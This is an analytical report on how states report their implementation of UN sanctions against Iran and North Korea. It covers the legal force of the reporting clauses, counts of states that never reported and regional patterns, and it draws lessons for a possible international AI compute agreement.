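# Missing national reports on UN sanctions against Iran and North Korea, and what they imply for an AI compute regime

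## How the Security Council asks states to report on sanctions

When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions on a country, other governments have to apply them. The Council has no customs service or coastguard and cannot close bank accounts. To learn what governments have done, it asks each for a national implementation report, which tells a UN committee what laws and measures the state uses to apply a particular resolution. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023), written for the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research centre, traces such requests back to 1966 and notes that some sanctions regimes do not include them.

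Since 2006 the Council has asked states to report on sanctions over the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran, and many states have never sent a report. An international agreement to control advanced AI chips and large data centres would face the same difficulty, because whoever ran it would need to know what some 190 governments were doing at home.

### From the Charter to national law

The Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. GAO's *North Korea Sanctions* (2015), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, cites Article 41 of that chapter, which covers measures short of armed force. Under Article 25, member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

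These obligations bind governments, but they do not by themselves bind the freight agent who books a container. In many countries, ignoring a resolution is not an offence until national law makes it one. A customs officer must also be empowered by domestic law to open the container. Atwood and colleagues single out writing an arms embargo into national law as a particularly important step because it shows outsiders whether the state can enforce the embargo on its own authority.

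Governments put Council decisions into national law in different ways and at different speeds. Pakistan's United Nations (Security Council) Act of 1948 lets the federal government give effect to them by order. The Government of Pakistan's *Consolidated SRO No 1287(I)2024* (2024) is one such order, on North Korea. China works in two stages. According to dates in Open Nuclear Network's *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime* (the DPRK is North Korea), the Chinese foreign ministry issued a circular within three days of each of three resolutions in 2016 and 2017. The matching proclamation on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, came 56 days after one resolution, 104 days after another and six months after the third. A state with ninety days to report may therefore have to do so before its rules are finished.

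### What the two series of resolutions restrict

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in a series of four resolutions. Resolution 1737 (December 2006) banned the supply of goods for uranium enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work and ballistic missiles, and froze the assets of listed people and companies. Resolution 1747 (March 2007) barred Iran from exporting arms. Resolution 1803 (March 2008) widened the range of banned goods and added a travel ban on some of the listed people. Resolution 1929 (June 2010) banned sales of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran, and called on states to inspect suspect cargo. The Council terminated all four in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered their return in August 2025 through a procedure known as snapback, but China and Russia dispute its effect.

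The North Korea series is longer and restricts much more ordinary trade. Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes* calls it the most complex set of restrictions the UN has ever imposed. Eight of the ten main resolutions contain a reporting clause (all but 2087 and 2356).

| Resolution | Adopted | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | Bans on supplying heavy weapons, missile technology and some luxury goods |
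| 1874 | June 2009 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports, and on all arms imports except small arms |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Bans on finance, technical training and brokering connected with arms |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Extension of the arms embargo to small arms |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Bans on buying further minerals and statues from North Korea, and on selling it new helicopters and ships |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Complete bans on North Korean coal, iron and seafood |
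| 2375 | September 2017 | Limits on refined petroleum; bans on North Korean textiles and on joint ventures |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Tighter oil limits (500,000 barrels of refined products a year); ban on selling machinery, vehicles and metals; return of North Korean workers within 24 months |

A sanctions committee oversees each series: the 1718 Committee for North Korea and the 1737 Committee for Iran. According to the UN Security Council's page on the 1718 Committee, it consists of all 15 Council members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its mandate is to examine states' reports, ask states for more information, and act on alleged violations.

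Each committee also had a panel of experts, independent specialists whom the UN appointed for a limited time to investigate violations and advise the committee. The committee decided what to do with their recommendations. The North Korea panel worked from June 2009 until its mandate ended on 30 April 2024.

### The life of a report

The reporting period starts when the Council adopts a resolution. Each of the eight North Korea resolutions has a clause on reporting, and its exact wording affects whether states are legally bound by it. After adoption, a note goes to the permanent missions, the offices that represent member states at the UN in New York. *SCA/6/06(9)*, a page kept by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the note that followed resolution 1718, when states had thirty days to report. The Council later allowed more time.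 Under resolutions 2270, 2321 and 2371, states had ninety days and then had to report again whenever the committee asked, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*. The Iran resolutions gave states sixty days.

New Council resolutions, rather than a yearly cycle, determine when states must report. In 2017, the Council adopted resolution 2375 only 37 days after resolution 2371, well before reports on the earlier resolution were due. Many states have responded by covering several resolutions in a single report, which the committee accepts. Atwood and colleagues point out that readers of these combined reports often cannot tell which measure implements which resolution.

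Each state drafts its report at home, usually with input from several ministries. The Small Arms Survey's *Arms Embargo Self-Assessment Tool* advises a national focal point, the official with overall responsibility, to begin by identifying everyone involved in sanctions. Its list starts with the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, finance, justice, trade and home affairs. In its report on resolution 2397, Ireland (2019), a well-organised state, described three competent authorities (the foreign ministry, the business ministry and the central bank) and a cross-departmental committee to coordinate them. Ireland sent that report on 1 May 2019, more than thirteen months after the ninety-day deadline.

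The state's mission then sends the finished text to the chair of the committee with a letter or a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note in the third person. The UN gives it a document number and publishes it on the committee's website. This can take only a few days, but it can also take longer. The UN record for Turkey (2017) shows a note dated 17 April and publication on 20 April. When the specialist news site NK News counted the reports on a 2016 resolution in *Forty-two UN states file N. Korea sanctions reports so far*, it warned that the UN might not yet have uploaded everything it had received. A state that appears silent in the first months after a deadline may have sent a report that the UN has not yet published.

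According to GAO, the committee uses the reports to find gaps in how states apply the sanctions and to identify states that need outreach, such as a briefing or technical help. The panel of experts also used them to see where governments were having trouble, and gave regular updates on which states had filed. Some also hope, as Atwood and colleagues do, that states will trust each other more when each can see what the others have done, though Atwood and colleagues call this an assumption. The committee's own reports to the Council give the number of national reports received but do not assess their quality.

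### What the committee asks for

States may write their reports in any form. The 1718 Committee's guidance, listed on the UN Security Council's website, includes an April 2018 notice on how to prepare and submit an implementation report and a fact sheet that groups the sanctions measures by theme. The committee also offers an optional checklist template. Turkey used a version of it in 2017 to report on six resolutions in seven pages.

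The template takes the requirements of the resolutions and asks two things about them, as Atwood and colleagues describe it:

- whether the state has adopted concrete measures, procedures, legislation, regulations or policies to meet the requirement;
- what those measures are, "in detail".

The template's second question creates most of the work. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* lists 21 types of sanction, from the arms embargo and the asset freeze to ship fuel, specialised teaching, seafood and luxury goods. A government that followed the template literally would have to find the law and the responsible agency for each one, even those covering trades in which its firms have never taken part.

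### A full report and a thin one

Japan's *Report to the Security Council pursuant to paragraph 40* (2016), on resolution 2270, comes close to what the committee has in mind. It is 13 pages long, and its covering note is dated 31 May 2016, exactly ninety days after the resolution was adopted. The report states Japan's political position on that January's nuclear test, then goes through the resolution paragraph by paragraph. On paragraph 11, for instance, Japan gave the number of people it had barred from entry and transit (16), the date the bar took effect (11 March 2016) and the immigration law it had used, all of which an outsider can check. On the paragraphs about expelling people who work for sanctioned bodies, Japan could only promise to act if such a case arose, though it did name the law it would use.

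Qatar (2024) is a two-page report on resolution 2397. It answers an August 2024 note in which the committee's chair invited states to send any additional information. Qatar stated that it had no financial ties with North Korea, had closed all North Korean businesses and had no North Korean workers left. It cited a 2019 counter-terrorism act and two decisions by its attorney general. It also described an electronic platform through which a national committee notifies customs, the passport office, the port and aviation authorities and the banks of changes to the sanctions list.

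Qatar's report is short, but both its contents and its gaps are informative. Qatar gave no figure for the workers it had sent home. The laws it cited deal with asset freezes and travel bans. It also listed the paragraphs of the resolution that its action plans cover, but left out paragraph 7, which bans selling North Korea machinery, vehicles and metals. The report doesn't explain how Qatar controls its exports.

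Many reports offer less than this. Atwood and colleagues collected phrases that recur in them, such as the claim that a state has "taken all measures required in the relevant Security Council resolutions to ensure their implementation", or has asked its departments to act within their own fields. A report made only of such sentences shows that the government knows about the resolution, but gives the committee no law, agency or date to follow up. Other states say they have no contact with North Korea and therefore give little information in reply to the template's questions.

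### Implementation reports and incident reports

Governments also send the committees incident reports, which are notices of a suspected violation or a seizure. These are due when such an event occurs, unlike implementation reports, which describe standing arrangements and are due after a resolution. For example, if a state suspects a ship of carrying banned cargo and the country whose flag it flies refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the first state must promptly send the 1718 Committee the details. The UN Panel of Experts (2011) made a similar distinction when it planned to raise the filing rate of both national implementation reports and "compliance-related" reports.

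The North Korea resolutions also require states to report some simple figures. States that supply crude oil to North Korea must report the amount every 90 days, and all states had to report on the North Korean workers they sent home, once after 15 months and again after 27. These reports are in addition to the implementation report that each state owes the committee.

The two main kinds of report reflect the difference between implementation and enforcement. Implementation is putting the laws, lists and agencies in place, and enforcement is using them in a particular case. Panama was enforcing the sanctions when it stopped the North Korean freighter *Chong Chon Gang* in July 2013 and found arms from Cuba hidden on board. The committee issued a guidance notice about the case a year later, and the company behind the shipment was added to the sanctions list, one of 32 listings that GAO attributed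 to the panel's investigations up to 2015. Implementation reports seldom have consequences of this kind.

The two kinds of information overlap in practice. The reporting clauses also cover steps that states have taken against violations, and some governments include real cases in their implementation reports. NK News' *37 states submit N. Korea sanctions implementation reports* (2017) singled out Italy, Romania and Singapore for concrete examples of enforcement. The committee needs cases like these, or incident reports, to learn whether a state has ever stopped a shipment, because a list of statutes shows only that it could.

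## Whether states are legally bound to report

Whether a government breaks international law by not sending an implementation report depends on which resolution asks for it. The two main studies describe the duty differently. Atwood and colleagues wrote in 2023 that states that had never filed a report on North Korea were "not meeting their legal obligations". In 2015, GAO wrote only that the UN "calls upon" its members to submit reports, a phrase UN drafters usually use for requests.

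Differences in date explain most of the disagreement. When GAO published its audit in May 2015, all three reporting clauses in the North Korea resolutions used "calls upon". The Council moved to binding language in 2017. A state that had never filed by 2022 had therefore missed at least two legally required reports, so Atwood and colleagues were right about all 62 such states. They go too far only in treating all eight North Korea clauses as obligations of the same kind.

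### The wording of the clauses

Most of the numbered paragraphs in a Council resolution open with a verb. "Decides", followed by "shall", is the standard form for an order. "Calls upon" is weaker, though lawyers disagree about how much weaker.

| Resolution | Paragraph | Verb | Deadline | What states must or should report on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Iran** | | | | |
| 1737 (December 2006) | 19 | "decides that all States shall report" | 60 days | Nuclear and missile trade bans, travel, asset freeze, specialised teaching |
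| 1747 (March 2007) | 8 | "calls upon" | 60 days | Arms transfers, travel, asset freeze, loans |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 13 | "calls upon" | 60 days | Wider goods ban, travel, asset freeze, banking, cargo inspection |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 31 | "calls upon" | 60 days | Heavy weapons, missiles, cargo, shipping, finance |
| **North Korea** | | | | |
| 1718 (October 2006) | 11 | "calls upon" | 30 days | Arms, luxury goods, asset freeze, travel ban |
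| 1874 (June 2009) | 22 | "calls upon" | 45 days, then on request | Widened arms embargo, new financial measures |
| 2094 (March 2013) | 25 | "calls upon" | 90 days, then on request | Whole resolution |
| 2270 (March 2016) | 40 | "calls upon" | 90 days, then on request | Whole resolution |
| 2321 (November 2016) | 36 | probably "calls upon" | 90 days, then on request | Whole resolution |
| 2371 (August 2017) | 18 | probably "decides … shall report" | 90 days, then on request | Whole resolution |
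| 2375 (September 2017) | 19 | "decides that Member States shall report" | 90 days, then on request | Whole resolution |
| 2397 (December 2017) | 17 | "decides that Member States shall report" | 90 days, then on request | Whole resolution |

The two series run in opposite directions. On Iran, the Council began with an order and then used the softer form three times. A United Nations press account of the meeting that adopted resolution 1737 matches the binding text: all states "were to report" within 60 days. On North Korea the Council began with requests and ended with orders. The switch came in the second half of 2017, certainly by resolution 2375 and probably one resolution earlier. (If China and Russia are right that the Iran resolutions no longer apply, the four Iran clauses bind nobody today.)

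### Article 25 and the Namibia test

Article 25 of the UN Charter binds member states to carry out only "the decisions of the Security Council", and it is hard to tell which parts of a resolution are decisions.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, dealt with this in an advisory opinion of 1971. South Africa was still governing Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate there, and the Council had declared its presence illegal in resolution 276. The Council then asked the Court what followed for other states. Some argued that Article 25 covered only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and that the wording of the resolution was in any case too mild to bind anyone. The Court rejected the first argument outright: Article 25 applies to any decision that the Council takes in accordance with the Charter. On the second, it held that the language needs careful analysis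 in each case, with regard to:

- the terms of the resolution;
- the discussions that led to it;
- the Charter provisions that the Council invoked;
- any other circumstances that help to show its legal consequences.

Paragraph 17 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* passes this test easily. In it, the Council "decides" that states "shall" report, and the resolution states that the Council was acting under Chapter VII and taking measures under Article 41. The next paragraph only "calls upon" states to redouble their efforts to apply the sanctions, so the Council used both forms and chose the stronger one for reports. It made the same distinction within paragraph 8 of the Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)*, which calls upon all states to cooperate with ship inspections, then decides what a flag state "shall" do if it refuses an inspection on the high seas.

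Paragraph 25 of resolution 2094 is a harder case. It asks for the same kind of report as paragraph 17 of resolution 2397, within the same ninety days and in almost the same words, but it opens with "calls upon". The Council invoked Chapter VII here too, but for the resolution as a whole, so this does not show which paragraphs are binding. The bans in the same resolution use "decides", so on the ordinary reading the Council ordered states to apply the sanctions but only asked them to report on doing so.

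A reasonable argument for the opposite view starts from the Namibia opinion itself. The paragraph of resolution 276 that told states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa also began with "calls upon", and the Court held that it was binding. The Charter uses the phrase similarly in Article 41, which Takeuchi (2020) quotes in *Smart Language*. Under that article, the Council may decide on measures and "may call upon" members to apply them, so calling upon a state can be a way of obliging it to act. Takeuchi, who once worked for the North Korea panel of experts, writes that all eight resolutions "require" reports.

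This reading is weaker for reports than it was for Namibia. Once the Council had declared South Africa's presence illegal, the Court could infer a duty not to support that presence. A ban on coal does not imply a duty to report in the same way, since a government can keep the coal out without reporting that it has done so. The change of verb in 2017 also counts against this reading, because the Council had little reason to rewrite the clause if "calls upon" already bound states to report.

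The second part of the Court's test, the discussions, is of limited help. According to an account of the debate on resolution 1737 on Iran Watch, a website on Iran's weapons programmes, the US representative said that the text was "not open to interpretation" and compelled all member states. That was one delegate's view of the whole resolution, and it could apply to the trade bans just as well as to the reporting clause.

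States must apply the sanctions whether or not they are bound to report. A state probably broke no rule by not reporting on resolution 2094, but it still had to enforce the bans. A late report on resolution 2397, such as Ireland's, is a breach even if the state is diligent in other ways.

### How little a binding clause settles

Paragraph 17 orders states to report the "concrete measures" they have taken but sets no minimum for what a report must contain. A government that sends two vague sentences on time can therefore at least argue that it has complied.

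Takeuchi found the same weakness in the more specific reporting duties of resolution 2397. The Council did not specify whether the reports on North Korean workers sent home should give numbers or dates. It asked for an explanation only if a state had sent home fewer than half of its North Korean workers in the first twelve months. Several governments then filed reports with no figures. Members also disagreed about whom the duty covered. In January 2020, 28 states circulated a letter arguing that it applied to all North Koreans earning income abroad, whatever their job or visa, and Russia replied that they had misread the paragraph.

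States had a binding duty to report their fuel deliveries to North Korea, but even when they did, the committee could not tell how close the country was to its limit. The yearly cap of 500,000 barrels is a volume, while governments reported in tons, and their published reports did not identify the type of fuel. In the first half of 2019, states declared about 29,044 tons. Takeuchi calculated that this came to some 197,500 barrels if all of it was diesel, or about 223,600 if all of it was petrol.

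The Council interprets its own resolutions, whereas in a national legal system a court or regulator would settle questions like these. Takeuchi points out that when the Council's members disagree, they are unlikely to agree on an official interpretation. The 1718 Committee has the same members, so it is unlikely to agree on one either.

### No penalty for silence

Neither paragraph 19 of resolution 2375 nor paragraph 17 of resolution 2397 attaches any consequence to a missing report. The Council instead asks the panel of experts to help states prepare their reports on time.

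The same two resolutions do attach consequences to refusing an inspection at sea. If a flag state refuses one and also will not send the ship to port, the committee must consider putting the ship on the sanctions list, and the flag state must strike a listed ship from its register. The UN Security Council also asked the committee to publish information regularly about the ships and flag states involved.

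The fuel rules go further and make reporting a condition of trade. Resolution 2397 bans sales of refined petroleum to North Korea unless they fall within an exception, and one condition of the exception is that the seller's government notifies the committee every thirty days. The UN Security Council set a similar condition for North Korean goods already under contract, which states could import for another thirty days if they notified the committee of the details. By contrast, a state that withholds a general implementation report does not lose any trade or permission to trade.

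Remedies outside the sanctions resolutions are mostly theoretical. The General Assembly can expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only on the Council's recommendation, and the UN has never expelled a member. A government could try to sue another at the International Court of Justice, which hears such cases only where both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over an unsent report. The committee can ask for further reports after the first ninety days, and the 2017 clauses require states to answer, but any one committee member can block such a request.

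The wording might still matter inside a government. Takeuchi notes that authorities generally need a legal basis before they put a UN measure into domestic law. An official who has to collect contributions from half a dozen ministries is also in a stronger position if the Council has ordered the report. If that effect is large, more states should file when the Council orders reports.

### Whether binding wording brought more reports

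The available figures do not show that states report more when they are legally bound to. According to Takeuchi, by 3 February 2020, 114 states had reported on resolution 2270, which "calls upon" states to report, and 92 had reported on resolution 2375, which uses the binding term "decides".

This comparison is biased against the binding clause in several ways. States had had almost four years to report on resolution 2270 and less than two and a half on resolution 2375. The Council also adopted resolutions 2371, 2375 and 2397 within five months. Resolution 2397 came only twelve days after reports on resolution 2375 were due, and a ministry already behind may well have given up on one report or waited to cover all three resolutions at once. Of the 670 reports that Atwood and colleagues counted up to October 2022, 154 dealt with more than one resolution. The resolutions also differed in subject.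 Atwood and colleagues suggest that the small-arms ban in resolution 2270 made it more relevant to African governments, which reported on it more than on any other.

Resolutions that use the same verb make a better comparison, because they show how much reporting varies for reasons other than wording. Resolutions 2094 and 2270 both use "calls upon" and both allow ninety days, but by October 2022 only 63 states had reported on resolution 2094, at least 51 fewer than on resolution 2270. In Europe, where governments have the staff to write reports, Atwood and colleagues found that 42 of 43 states had reported on resolution 1718 but only 23 on resolution 2094. The verb cannot explain these differences, and they are larger than the gap between resolutions 2270 and 2375, so any effect of the binding form would be hard to detect.

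Reporting might have fallen even further in late 2017 if the Council had kept to "calls upon". The North Korea series can't rule this out, because all its binding clauses come at the end, when governments had the most resolutions to deal with. In the Iran series, the binding clause comes first, in resolution 1737. If binding language matters, that resolution should have drawn more reports than the three that followed. But a higher count could also come from its being first, because the first resolution in a series may attract more attention. Resolution 1718, the first in the North Korea series, is among the most reported there even though its clause is non-binding.

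## How many states never reported

By October 2022, 62 of the 192 UN members other than North Korea had never filed an implementation report on North Korea, according to Atwood and colleagues. By the end of 2013, 89 of the 192 members other than Iran had never filed one on Iran. The Iran committee's yearly reports give a total for each resolution and list the states that filed, but they don't give the number that filed nothing, so the figure of 89 comes from counting the names on the list.

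Both figures include only non-reporting states, meaning those that have never filed a report on any resolution in the series. A state that sent two paragraphs in 2007 and nothing since is a partial reporter, so neither figure includes it.

### North Korea, 2010 to 2022

| Date | States with no report | Share of 192 | Resolutions asking for reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 111 | 58% | 2 |
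| April 2015 | 94 | 49% | 3 |
| October 2022 | 62 | 32% | 8 |

The 192 states in the first row are all the UN's members in 2010, including North Korea. South Sudan joined in 2011, so the 192 in the other two rows are all the members except North Korea. The 111 may therefore include North Korea, which nobody expects to report on sanctions against itself.

The middle row comes from GAO, which wrote that 158 of the UN's 193 members had failed to report on at least one of the three resolutions then in force, and that 94 of the 158 had reported on none. Its appendix, which lists every member state, shows 95 with no report, 63 that had reported on some of the resolutions, and 35 that had reported on all three. The 95 include North Korea, which GAO evidently left out of the 94 but kept in the 158. The panel of experts sent 95 reminder letters to non-reporting states at about the same time, which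 supports a figure of about 95.

In a heading, GAO put the shortfall at "more than half" of all member states. That is true of the 158 states missing at least one report, but just under half of all member states had never reported.

Between April 2015 and October 2022, 32 states filed for the first time. Some of them then reported on nearly everything. El Salvador had filed nothing by April 2015, but by 2022 it had reported on all eight resolutions. Sudan and Tunisia also started from nothing and reached six or more. (Why so many states began reporting after 2016 is a matter for a later section.)

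The number of states that have never reported can only fall unless the UN admits new members, so the 2022 count of 62 is the maximum for 2026. States have continued to file reports since that count, including a two-page report from Qatar in 2024, but Qatar was not among the 62 because it had already reported on two resolutions by April 2015.

### Reports on each North Korea resolution

The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) has the fullest recent set of the committee's own totals by resolution. The April 2015 column below comes from adding up the entries in GAO's appendix, and the last column gives later counts where they exist.

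| Resolution | April 2015 | December 2018 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | 92 | – | – |
| 1874 (2009) | 80 | – | – |
| 2094 (2013) | 37 | – | 63 (October 2022) |
| 2270 (March 2016) | – | 111 | 114 (February 2020) |
| 2321 (November 2016) | – | 102 | – |
| 2371 (August 2017) | – | 84 | – |
| 2375 (September 2017) | – | 83 | 92 (February 2020) |
| 2397 (December 2017) | – | 66 | – |

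The totals in the committee's report for 2018 count all national reports received since each resolution was adopted, although the wording ("the Committee received 111 reports") could suggest that all 111 arrived that year. This is why Takeuchi's count for resolution 2270 was only three higher in February 2020.

The December 2018 totals fall with every new resolution, partly because states had had less time to report on the later ones.

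Atwood and colleagues also sorted states by how much they had reported. Of the 130 states that had filed at least once by October 2022:

- 69 had reported on seven or eight resolutions;
- 26 on five or six;
- 18 on three or four;
- 17 on one or two.

States therefore tend to report either on most resolutions or on none. The two largest groups are the 69 states that reported on most resolutions and the 62 that never reported.

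If every state had answered every request, the committee would have received 1,536 reports, 192 for each of eight resolutions. Atwood and colleagues' counts by region and resolution add up to 765, almost exactly half. This measure is harsher than the count of 62 states that never reported, since two-thirds of states have filed at least one report. It is arguably more useful to a committee that wants to know how states apply a particular ban.

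### Iran, 2007 to 2013

The first count for Iran comes from a briefing to the Council in June 2007, six months after resolution 1737. By then 73 states had reported, 50 of them in the previous ninety days, so most of the 73 had missed the first deadline in February (UN Security Council, *73 Member States Have Reported on Iran Sanctions Implementation*, 2007). A year later the committee's chair gave separate totals for three resolutions (UN Department of Public Information, *Chairman of Security Council Committee Monitoring Sanctions Against Iran*, 2008).

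The later figures come from the UN Security Council's yearly reports, titled *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)*. The 2010 report is the first with totals for all four resolutions. The 2012 report, which the chair sent to the Council in April 2012, gives the figures for the end of 2011, and the January 2013 report gives those for the end of 2012.

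| Date | 1737 | 1747 | 1803 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 89 | 76 | 51 | – |
| End of 2010 | 92 | 79 | 68 | 45 |
| End of 2011 | 96 | 83 | 77 | 77 |
| End of 2012 | 96 | 85 | 79 | 80 |

All but a few of the reports on the first resolution had arrived by mid-2008. Reports on Resolution 1929 took longer. They were due by August 2010, but the committee had received only 45 by the end of that year and 77 a year later. The number of states that had not reported on that resolution therefore fell from 147 at the end of 2010 to 115 at the end of 2011.

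By then, few reports were still arriving. In 2013 the committee received only one, from Saudi Arabia, according to the UN Security Council's report of the same title (December 2013). Saudi Arabia had reported before, so the number of states that had ever reported did not change.

The annexes to these reports list the states that filed, with the document number of each filing. The annex for 2011 lists 101 states, so 91 of the 192 UN members other than Iran had filed nothing. The annex for 2012 adds Armenia and Turkmenistan, each with a single report covering all four resolutions, which brings the totals to 103 states with a report and 89 without one. Therefore, at most 89 states had never reported when the Council terminated the four resolutions in January 2016.

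### Why 96 reports do not mean 96 silent states

The number of non-reporting states can't be worked out from the committee's totals, although these are easier to find than its annexes. The figures for the end of 2011 show why.

The committee counted 96 reports on resolution 1737. If each came from a different state, then 96 of the 192 states other than Iran had not reported on that resolution. Some of those 96 may have reported on one of the three later resolutions, but the total for resolution 1737 doesn't show how many.

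- **The most there could be is 96.** This would be the answer if every state that reported on a later resolution had also reported on resolution 1737.
- **The fewest there could be is 0.** The later resolutions drew 83, 77 and 77 reports. If these had come mainly from states that skipped resolution 1737, they would have been more than enough to cover the remaining 96.

If we know only how many of N states reported under each resolution, the number that never reported under any of them is at most N minus the largest total. It is at least N minus the sum of the totals, or zero if that sum is larger than N. Here the sum is 333, which is more than the number of states, so the lower limit is zero.

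Ninety-one states never reported, a number that can only be found from a list of names. Five states reported on other resolutions but not on resolution 1737, including Jamaica, which reported only on resolution 1803, and Namibia and San Marino, which reported only on resolution 1929.

The upper limit is close to the truth here because states that report at all usually report on the first resolution. The same was true of North Korea in April 2015, when the largest total was 92, for resolution 1718. That gave an upper limit of 100 states that had never reported, and the true figure was 94.

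The shortcut becomes less accurate as resolutions accumulate, because states have more chances to report on one and skip the others. At least 114 states had reported on resolution 2270 by October 2022. That gives an upper limit of 78 states that never reported, well above the 62 that Atwood and colleagues found by checking each state.

### Where the non-reporting states are

Atwood and colleagues group their 62 by UN statistical region. GAO's appendix and the Iran annexes list states by name, so those states can be sorted into the same regions. The last column gives each region's share of all 670 reports on North Korea.

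| Region | States | None on Iran, end of 2013 | None on North Korea, April 2015 | None on North Korea, October 2022 | Share of North Korea reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 43 | 47 | 30 | 8% |
| Americas | 35 | 19 | 21 | 15 | 13% |
| Asia | 46 | 13 | 14 | 7 | 31% |
| Europe | 43 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 44% |
| Oceania | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3% |
| **Total** | **192** | **89** | **94** | **62** | |

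(The Asian row leaves out whichever of the two countries is under the sanctions in question. North Korea is thus one of the 13 on Iran, and Iran is one of the 14 on North Korea in 2015.)

The regional pattern is much the same for both sanctions regimes. Almost all European states and most Asian states report, but most states in Africa and Oceania had filed nothing by the middle of the last decade. Oceania has the highest share of non-reporting states, as 10 of its 14 have never reported on North Korea. But these are mostly very small island states, and Africa accounts for almost half of the 62 non-reporting states.

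Africa has also changed the most. Between 2015 and 2022, 17 African states reported on North Korea for the first time, more than in all other regions combined. Africa still has the most states that have never reported, so the usual description of it as the region with the weakest record is correct by that measure, but it leaves out this change. In Oceania, only Vanuatu reported for the first time.

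Reporting varies widely within Africa. Libya is the only northern African state that has never reported. Half of the 18 eastern African states have reported, as have three of the five in southern Africa, but only seven of the 25 in western and central Africa have. In the Americas, most of the states that have never reported are in the Caribbean. Seven states in the Americas have reported on all eight resolutions, including Brazil, Guatemala, the Dominican Republic and the United States.

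Atwood and colleagues found that North Korea's seven closest neighbours had each reported on all eight resolutions. Of the next 13 closest states, only two had reported on seven or more, and three had never reported.

States with large ports also reported more than others in their region. Atwood and colleagues identified 42 states that had at least one of the world's biggest container ports in 2020. The African states among them had reported on 5.7 resolutions on average, compared with 2.3 for Africa as a whole. In the Americas the figures were 6.5 and 3.1. Nine countries handled about two-thirds of the world's port traffic, and eight of them had reported on every resolution. The ninth, the United Arab Emirates, had reported on five.

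This is somewhat reassuring, because embargoed goods have to pass through some country's port. But states with busy ports don't always report, as two Asian examples show. Bangladesh had one of the hundred largest ports in 2020 and had still filed nothing on North Korea by October 2022. Malaysia had filed nothing on North Korea by April 2015, although the panel of experts had named it as a place where North Korea used intermediaries to move money. Malaysia was also missing from the Iran annexes. It has probably reported on North Korea since, because Atwood and colleagues name only Bangladesh as an exception among the Asian states with big ports.

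The two sets of non-reporting states overlap heavily. Comparing the Iran annexes with GAO's appendix shows that 77 of the 191 states other than Iran and North Korea had reported on neither sanctions regime. Another 16, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Iraq and Oman, had reported on Iran but not on North Korea. Eleven, including Chile, Mongolia and Uganda, had reported on North Korea but not on Iran.

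Most non-reporting states reported on neither regime, so their silence had little to do with which country was under sanctions. The 27 states that reported on only one regime are a useful exception because each had shown that it could write at least one such report.

### Other ways to miscount

The word "report" means different things in different sources. Atwood and colleagues counted documents, for a total of 670. They counted an addendum or correction as another document if a state sent it separately, which makes the amount of reporting look larger, and counted a combined report on several resolutions as one document, which makes it look smaller.

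North Korea's seven closest neighbours sent between nine and 15 documents each, while ten other states covered seven or eight resolutions in one or two documents. Dividing 670 by the number of states would therefore be a poor measure of how much any of them had reported.

The Iran committee counted reports separately for each resolution. Colombia sent it a single report covering all four resolutions, which added four to the committee's totals. The method of Atwood and colleagues would count that report once, so the sum of the Iran totals should not be compared with the 670.

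The Iran committee also seems to have counted each state only once per resolution, even if the state reported more than once. Albania, Algeria and Panama each filed reports on resolution 1737 in both 2007 and 2011, so a count of every document would have come to at least 99. The committee printed 96, which matches the number of states with an entry in that column. The assumption in the worked example therefore holds here, but it would fail for a total that included repeat reports or addenda. If 96 documents had come from only 93 states, the upper limit on states that never reported would have been 99 instead of 96.

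The official totals also contain small errors. Armenia and Turkmenistan reported on all four Iran resolutions in 2012. The totals for resolutions 1747 and 1803 rose by two, but the total for resolution 1737 stayed at 96 when it should have risen to 98. Errors this small do not change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two between years.

Some entries are not from states. The European Union filed its own reports on two Iran resolutions, and GAO's appendix lists an EU report on resolution 1718. Both lists put the EU in a separate section at the end, but a hurried count of states could easily include it.

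A few reports are missing from the public record. The Iran committee published each report unless the state asked for confidentiality. The annexes list Thailand as having reported on resolutions 1737 and 1747 but mark both reports "not published". A researcher who counted only the documents on the committee's website would have missed those two reports but still counted Thailand as a reporting state, because it published its later ones. A state whose only report was confidential might not be counted if the committee also left it off the list.

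Late reports create a different problem. A current list shows which states have ever reported, but only an old list or the dates on the documents can show which reports the committee was missing at an earlier time. In a table compiled in 2022, El Salvador looks the same as a state that met every deadline, though it filed nothing in the first eight and a half years. Late reporting was also common under Resolution 2094. Reports were due in June 2013, but only 37 states had reported by April 2015, and 63 had by October 2022. At least 26 of the 63, about two in five, were therefore nearly two years late or more.

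Finally, it matters whether a source means states that never reported or states that missed at least one report. GAO wrote that members "that have not submitted one or more reports" included major transit points such as the United Arab Emirates, and countries that North Korea had reportedly used as intermediaries, such as Thailand. Neither country belongs on a list of states that never reported. GAO's appendix shows that the Emirates had reported on resolution 1718 but not on 1874 or 2094, and that Thailand had reported on the first two. The Emirates had also reported on three of the four Iran resolutions by the end of 2010.

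## What a report, or its absence, shows about implementation

Missing reports matter to the sanctions only if they reveal something about what states actually do. Atwood and colleagues believe that they do. In their view, patchy and vague reporting hampers the panel of experts and gives North Korea more room for evasion. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A state that doesn't report probably doesn't implement the sanctions.
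2. Evaders work through states that don't implement the sanctions.
3. Monitors can't see what happens in those states.

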